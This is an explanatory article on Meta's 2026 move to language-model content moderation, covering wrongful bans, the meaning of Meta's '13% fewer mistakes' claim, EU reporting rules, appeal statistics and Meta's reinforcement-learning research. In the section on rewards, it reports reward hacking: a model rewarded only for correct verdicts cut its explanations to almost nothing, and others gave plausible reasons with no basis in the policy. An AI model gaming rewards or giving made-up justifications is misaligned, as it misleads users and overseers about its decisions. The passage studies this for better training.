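*Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only to more AI. Meta had said in March that people would keep "a key role" in some decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts. But Meta still runs older software alongside the language models, so a wrongful ban could come from either.

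The most detailed complaints appeared in November, when Meta employees spoke to the Guardian. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises their accounts. They said the AI systems missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and one employee had tried to contact teams that no longer existed. Even users who knew someone at Meta found it hard to reach a person who could correct a mistake.

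These accounts come from anonymous employees, some of whose colleagues had lost their jobs, and they include no counts of wrong decisions. They also describe two changes at once. If a platform halves the team that corrects errors, more errors will last long enough for users to notice, even if the model makes no more errors than people did. But employees can see problems that outsiders can't, and the November accounts are consistent with those in the June report.

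### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta replied to both newspapers that, on average, its models made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing the rules and found 10% more violations. In November, it attributed the figures to its "latest tests", although they were the same ones it had given in June. In the statement, Meta didn't name the model it had tested.

Both figures are relative, so the absolute improvement depends on how well the reviewers did. If 20 of every 100 posts they removed were innocent, a 13% reduction would leave about 17. If only 2 were innocent, it would leave about 1.7. If the models found 10% more violations than the reviewers, the reviewers found at most 91% of all violations (1 ÷ 1.1), but they may have found only 30%. In that case, the models found 33% and still missed two-thirds. Recall can be low on a real platform, as it was for Bluesky's moderation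 system.

"Mistakes" could also mean the number of wrongful removals or their share of all removals. Suppose reviewers remove 100 posts and are right about 90, and the models find 10% more violations, 99 instead of 90. If the number of wrongful removals falls by 13%, from 10 to 8.7, precision rises from 90% to 91.9%. If their share falls by 13%, precision rises to 91.3%. Either would be an improvement, but smaller than most readers would infer from "13% fewer mistakes".

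What counts as a mistake also depends on whose decisions are treated as correct, and Meta doesn't identify in its statement whose decisions served as reference labels. According to heise online, the models were trained partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If the reference labels came from the same kind of decision, the models were tested against a standard they had been trained on.

A model can score better than individual reviewers without understanding the policy better than they do. In the earlier example, where annotators split 60 to 40 on a fifth of posts, a model that always gives the majority view disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator on 8% of posts, while a second annotator disagrees on 9.6%. If disagreements are counted as mistakes, the model makes 17% fewer, a larger gain than the one Meta reports.

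Meta's figure is an average, so some users could be worse off. Suppose reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 900 in English and 100 in other languages. If the models make 702 in English and 168 in other languages, the total falls by 13%, to 870, but mistakes in other languages rise by 68%. Meta's figures and its employees' accounts could therefore both be true. Results could also vary between rules. In March, Meta had reported over 60% fewer mistakes on sexual solicitation. If its later average came from comparable tests, the models did much worse on some other rules.

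### Fewer removals and fewer mistakes

Meta has published some absolute figures from before the 2026 rollout. In the third quarter of 2025, its precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle. At that precision, there were more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months.

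Meta also said that it had removed less than 0.1% of content in error. This is much lower than the 10% error rate implied by a precision of 90% because it counts the same mistakes as a share of everything that people posted, not just of what was removed. A user whose post has been removed has more reason to care about the 10% figure, which means there is about a one in ten chance that the removal was wrong.

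Based on these counts, if language models reduced wrongful removals on Facebook by 13%, there would be about 4.7 million fewer each quarter, leaving nearly 32 million. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because Meta compared the models with human reviewers, whereas software made many of the removals.

A platform can also reduce its mistakes by removing less. In January 2025, Meta announced changes meant to allow more speech, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says it had since cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. Social Media Today objected that fewer removals would naturally mean fewer mistakes. If a platform goes from 1,000 removals with 100 mistakes to 250 removals with 25 mistakes, it has cut mistakes by 75%, but its precision is still 90%. Social Media Today also pointed to a 20% drop in Meta's proactive detection of bullying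 and harassment (finding posts before users report them). Reports of wrongful removals should therefore also include the number of violations missed.

Readers will also have to wait longer for new figures, because Meta switched from quarterly to half-yearly reports with *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The enforcement data it published that March covered the second half of 2025, before language models had taken over half of the review requests.

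### Rewards for reasoning from the policy

Meta's research shows in more detail how a company might train such a model, although it doesn't reveal what Facebook uses. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives rewards for good ones. The usual alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce answers written in advance.

For each post, the model writes a group of answers, each with its reasoning and a verdict, and each answer *i* receives a reward *Rᵢ*. The training software then calculates how much better or worse the answer was than the others in its group:

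advantage of answer *i* = (*Rᵢ* − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Training adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all the answers to the same post, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If one of four answers has the right verdict and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that post.

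Liu and colleagues had a model answer each of 677 training posts six times and selected the 61 on which its verdicts varied. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, against 0.87 for the full set. The other posts added little because the model was nearly always right or nearly always wrong about them. More generally, reinforcement learning with a few hundred labels often matched supervised training with tens of thousands.

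That matters a lot to a platform whose experts need months to produce a few thousand good labels. It also gives each label more influence. People will disagree about some of the posts that a model labels inconsistently too, so one expert's reading of an ambiguous word could shape the model's decisions on millions of posts.

Rewarding only the correct verdict worked badly. The model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until it gave an almost empty reason followed by "true" or "false". Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The explanations also seemed to contain fewer factual errors as training went on, but mainly because they contained fewer statements. Models given supervised training first still wrote tidily structured explanations, but they increasingly gave plausible reasons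 that fitted the verdict and had no basis in the policy.

Software can check a program by running it, and can check many steps in a mathematical argument. Moderation has no such "safety compiler", as Liu and colleagues put it, to test each step from the policy to the verdict. They therefore combined four rewards with equal weight:

- a correct verdict;
- the required format;
- an explanation of suitable length;
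- a good score on a rubric, a list of questions about whether the reasoning followed the instructions and applied the policy correctly.

Another language model or a human annotator scored the rubric. In a profile-matching task, for example, the judge had to check whether the reasoning included a correct comparison of the two profile pictures.

The table shows the results on one of Meta's internal tasks for two small open-weight models.

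| Model | Rewards used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Verdict and format | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | Verdict, format and length | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | All four | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Verdict and format | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Verdict, format and length | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | All four | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

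Rewarding the reasoning also improved both models' verdicts. The margins of error are wide (0.41 to 0.58 for Qwen3's lowest F1 and 0.51 to 0.71 for its highest), so the size of the gain is uncertain. Even with all four rewards, almost half of the flagged content broke no rules.

Reinforcement learning also made the model more consistent. On a second task, a single run was right 72% of the time after supervised training and 82% after reinforcement learning was added. Following earlier research, Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to choose an answer it could already reach. On a third task, they asked the model for a first verdict, then answers to smaller factual questions, such as whether the content included a link, and then a final verdict. The extra questions made the model's probabilities much more useful for choosing a threshold. With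 the threshold set so that 90% of flags were correct, the model caught 59% of violations, compared with 5% without the questions.

The paper doesn't settle whether Meta's models are better than its reviewers, because the experiments compare ways of training a model. The paper also identifies the tasks only by number, so readers can't tell which rules they cover. The figures vary with the set-up. In the experiment with 677 posts, the same Qwen3 model reached 0.87 on what the paper calls the same task, far above the 0.61 in the table. When a language model scores the rubric, a well-written but mistaken argument might earn a good score, especially if that model misreads the policy in the same way.

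### What EU law makes visible

The EU's Digital Services Act requires some of the information missing from Meta's 13% figure. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error for each of the EU's 24 official languages. A platform whose models did well in English but badly in Hungarian would therefore have to publish the difference.

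The Act itself doesn't define an error or specify whose judgment should count, so two platforms can publish the same rate and mean different things by it. The requirement also doesn't help users who write in Bengali or Tamil. The Association for Progressive Communications, a network of digital rights groups, warns in *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that cuts to safety teams are most dangerous where online abuse has already led to offline violence.

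When a platform restricts a post, it must also tell the user which law or platform rule the post broke and why, and disclose any use of automated tools in the decision. Meta now notifies nearly all affected users when it restricts a post because a government reported it as illegal, according to Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

Language models make it easy to write a reason for every decision, and a specific reason is more helpful than a standard message about "community standards". But a model trained only to reach the right verdict can give a reason that had nothing to do with that verdict, as Meta found in experiments. A user who receives that reason might argue against the wrong point on appeal.

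The EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform may not leave those decisions to automated tools alone, such as by having only AI review a complaint about a deleted account. However, a reviewer who approved the model's proposal after a few seconds might satisfy the rule's wording, because the Act doesn't specify how closely the person must look.

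A user who loses an appeal can take the case to a certified dispute body. These bodies' decisions don't bind the platform, but they are among the few outside judgments on individual posts.

### Why appeals don't give an error rate

Platforms often publish the share of appeals that succeed. This figure can overstate the error rate across all removals, because people who think they have been treated unfairly are more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, users appeal 500 of the removals and the platform reverses 200. The reversal rate is 40%, but the share of all 10,000 removals that were wrong could be much lower.

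The overall error rate depends on how many wrongly treated users appealed. If half of them did, there were 400 wrongful removals, or 4% of the total. If only a fifth did, there were 1,000, or 10%. The published figures would be the same in both cases, so they show only that at least 200 of the removals were wrong, assuming that the platform decided the appeals correctly.

The number of reversals can fall even if decisions have not improved. A platform could reduce reversals by hiding the appeal button, for example. If the employees who spoke to the Guardian are right that users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed, Meta's successful appeals might fall while its wrongful removals rise. Reversals can also fall if appeals go to the same model that removed the post, because it may repeat its error, and the platform will then count the removal as correct.

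Appeals also provide little evidence about violations that stay up, because the user who posted one has no reason to complain. Someone else has to see the post, report it and then object when the platform does nothing. Dupré notes that Futurism, which published her article, had found AI-generated videos of child abuse that Meta left up even after users reported them, and a count of wrongful removals would not include those cases.

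Cases at outside dispute bodies are even less typical, because the user must have heard of the body and cared enough to continue the dispute. These bodies' decisions are more useful for identifying which rules cause trouble. If a body keeps reversing removals under the same exception, the platform has good reason to check its prompt.

A random sample would give a much better estimate. The platform would draw posts from all those it had ruled on, including those it left up, and ask trained people to judge them without seeing the model's decisions. To estimate a precision of about 90% to within two percentage points, it would need roughly 860 removed posts (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.02²). Doing this separately for all 24 EU languages would take about 21,000 posts, which is a lot of careful labelling but far fewer than the tens of millions of posts that Meta wrongly removes each quarter. Estimating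 missed violations would take larger samples, since most of the posts left up break no rules.

### The Oversight Board's requests

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust, responded to the announcement within days. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the Board's four co-chairs welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and better moderation in languages that had received little attention. They also warned that the models still struggled with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and might fail to keep up with a fast-moving crisis.

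They mainly asked Meta to publish the results of its tests, including "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They wanted to see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, which an average can't show. They also called for regular audits of actual decisions and for independent oversight, whether people or machines do the moderating.

By October, the Oversight Board had received early, confidential access to Meta's system and was preparing guidance for the whole industry. It asked the public how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a person should review a post, and how outsiders could audit the results. It also asked for research on languages with little training data and on images, video and audio. The Board can now check some of Meta's claims, but other people have to trust its conclusions while its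 access is confidential. Turner reports that the Board has also begun its first review of how Meta disables accounts.

In one reply, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the caption "6 million" and a juice box emoji. "Juice" sounds like "Jews", so the caption celebrates the Holocaust without using a word that a filter would catch. To recognize this, a model has to connect the sound of an English word with a picture and a historical number. Any competent moderator who knows the code will flag the video, so the difficulty is knowing the code, not the wording of the rule. Meta says its new systems can learn such codes quickly, a claim that published tests could confirm.

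### Reasons as well as verdicts

In *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024), the legal scholar Tao Huang argues that accuracy is a misleading measure because it treats easy and hard cases alike. In easy cases, Huang says, users are entitled to a quick, correct decision and openness about how the platform reached it. In hard cases, people can reasonably disagree about the answer, so the decision's legitimacy depends on a reasoned justification and a chance for users to take part.

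The bus-stop post is easy to judge in full but hard to judge without its last sentence. Deleting the shortened post might match the reference label, but the user could still fairly ask how the platform had interpreted "clear", whether it applied the same interpretation to other people's posts, and who could change that interpretation.

Human moderation often didn't answer them either, since frontline reviewers had little discretion and little time to write a justification. For many posts, the realistic alternative to a model's decision is a hurried decision by a person, one by an older classifier that can't produce explanations, or no decision at all, so it would be unfair to compare a model's routine decisions with a judge's written opinions.

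The simplest argument for automation is that people can't read everything that billions of users post, and a scam or a threat can do its harm within minutes. Models can also protect moderators, since there is little reason to make a person watch a video of a killing if a model can recognise it. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes human review as vital for understanding context but also costly, hard to scale and often psychologically harmful. Meta has sent much of this work to poorly paid contractors in Kenya, who had to look at some of the most disturbing material on its platforms.

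Huang thinks language models can contribute more in other ways than by raising accuracy: they can separate hard cases from easy ones, explain decisions, gather context for human reviewers and help users take part. Separating hard cases from easy ones is difficult because models often give a firm answer to a question that divides people. Two-stage screening depends on this separation, since the first model has to pick out the posts that need a second look.

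Such a system also needs enough people to handle the hard cases. Meta says experts will still write its policies and make the most complex decisions, but its employees describe teams that have lost up to half of their staff. Protecting moderators is mainly a reason to automate the review of graphic material, which Meta lists among the work that suits machines. It is a much weaker reason to stop using people for disputes about quoted slurs, where a reviewer needs time to read the thread and, in many countries, a good knowledge of a language other than English.
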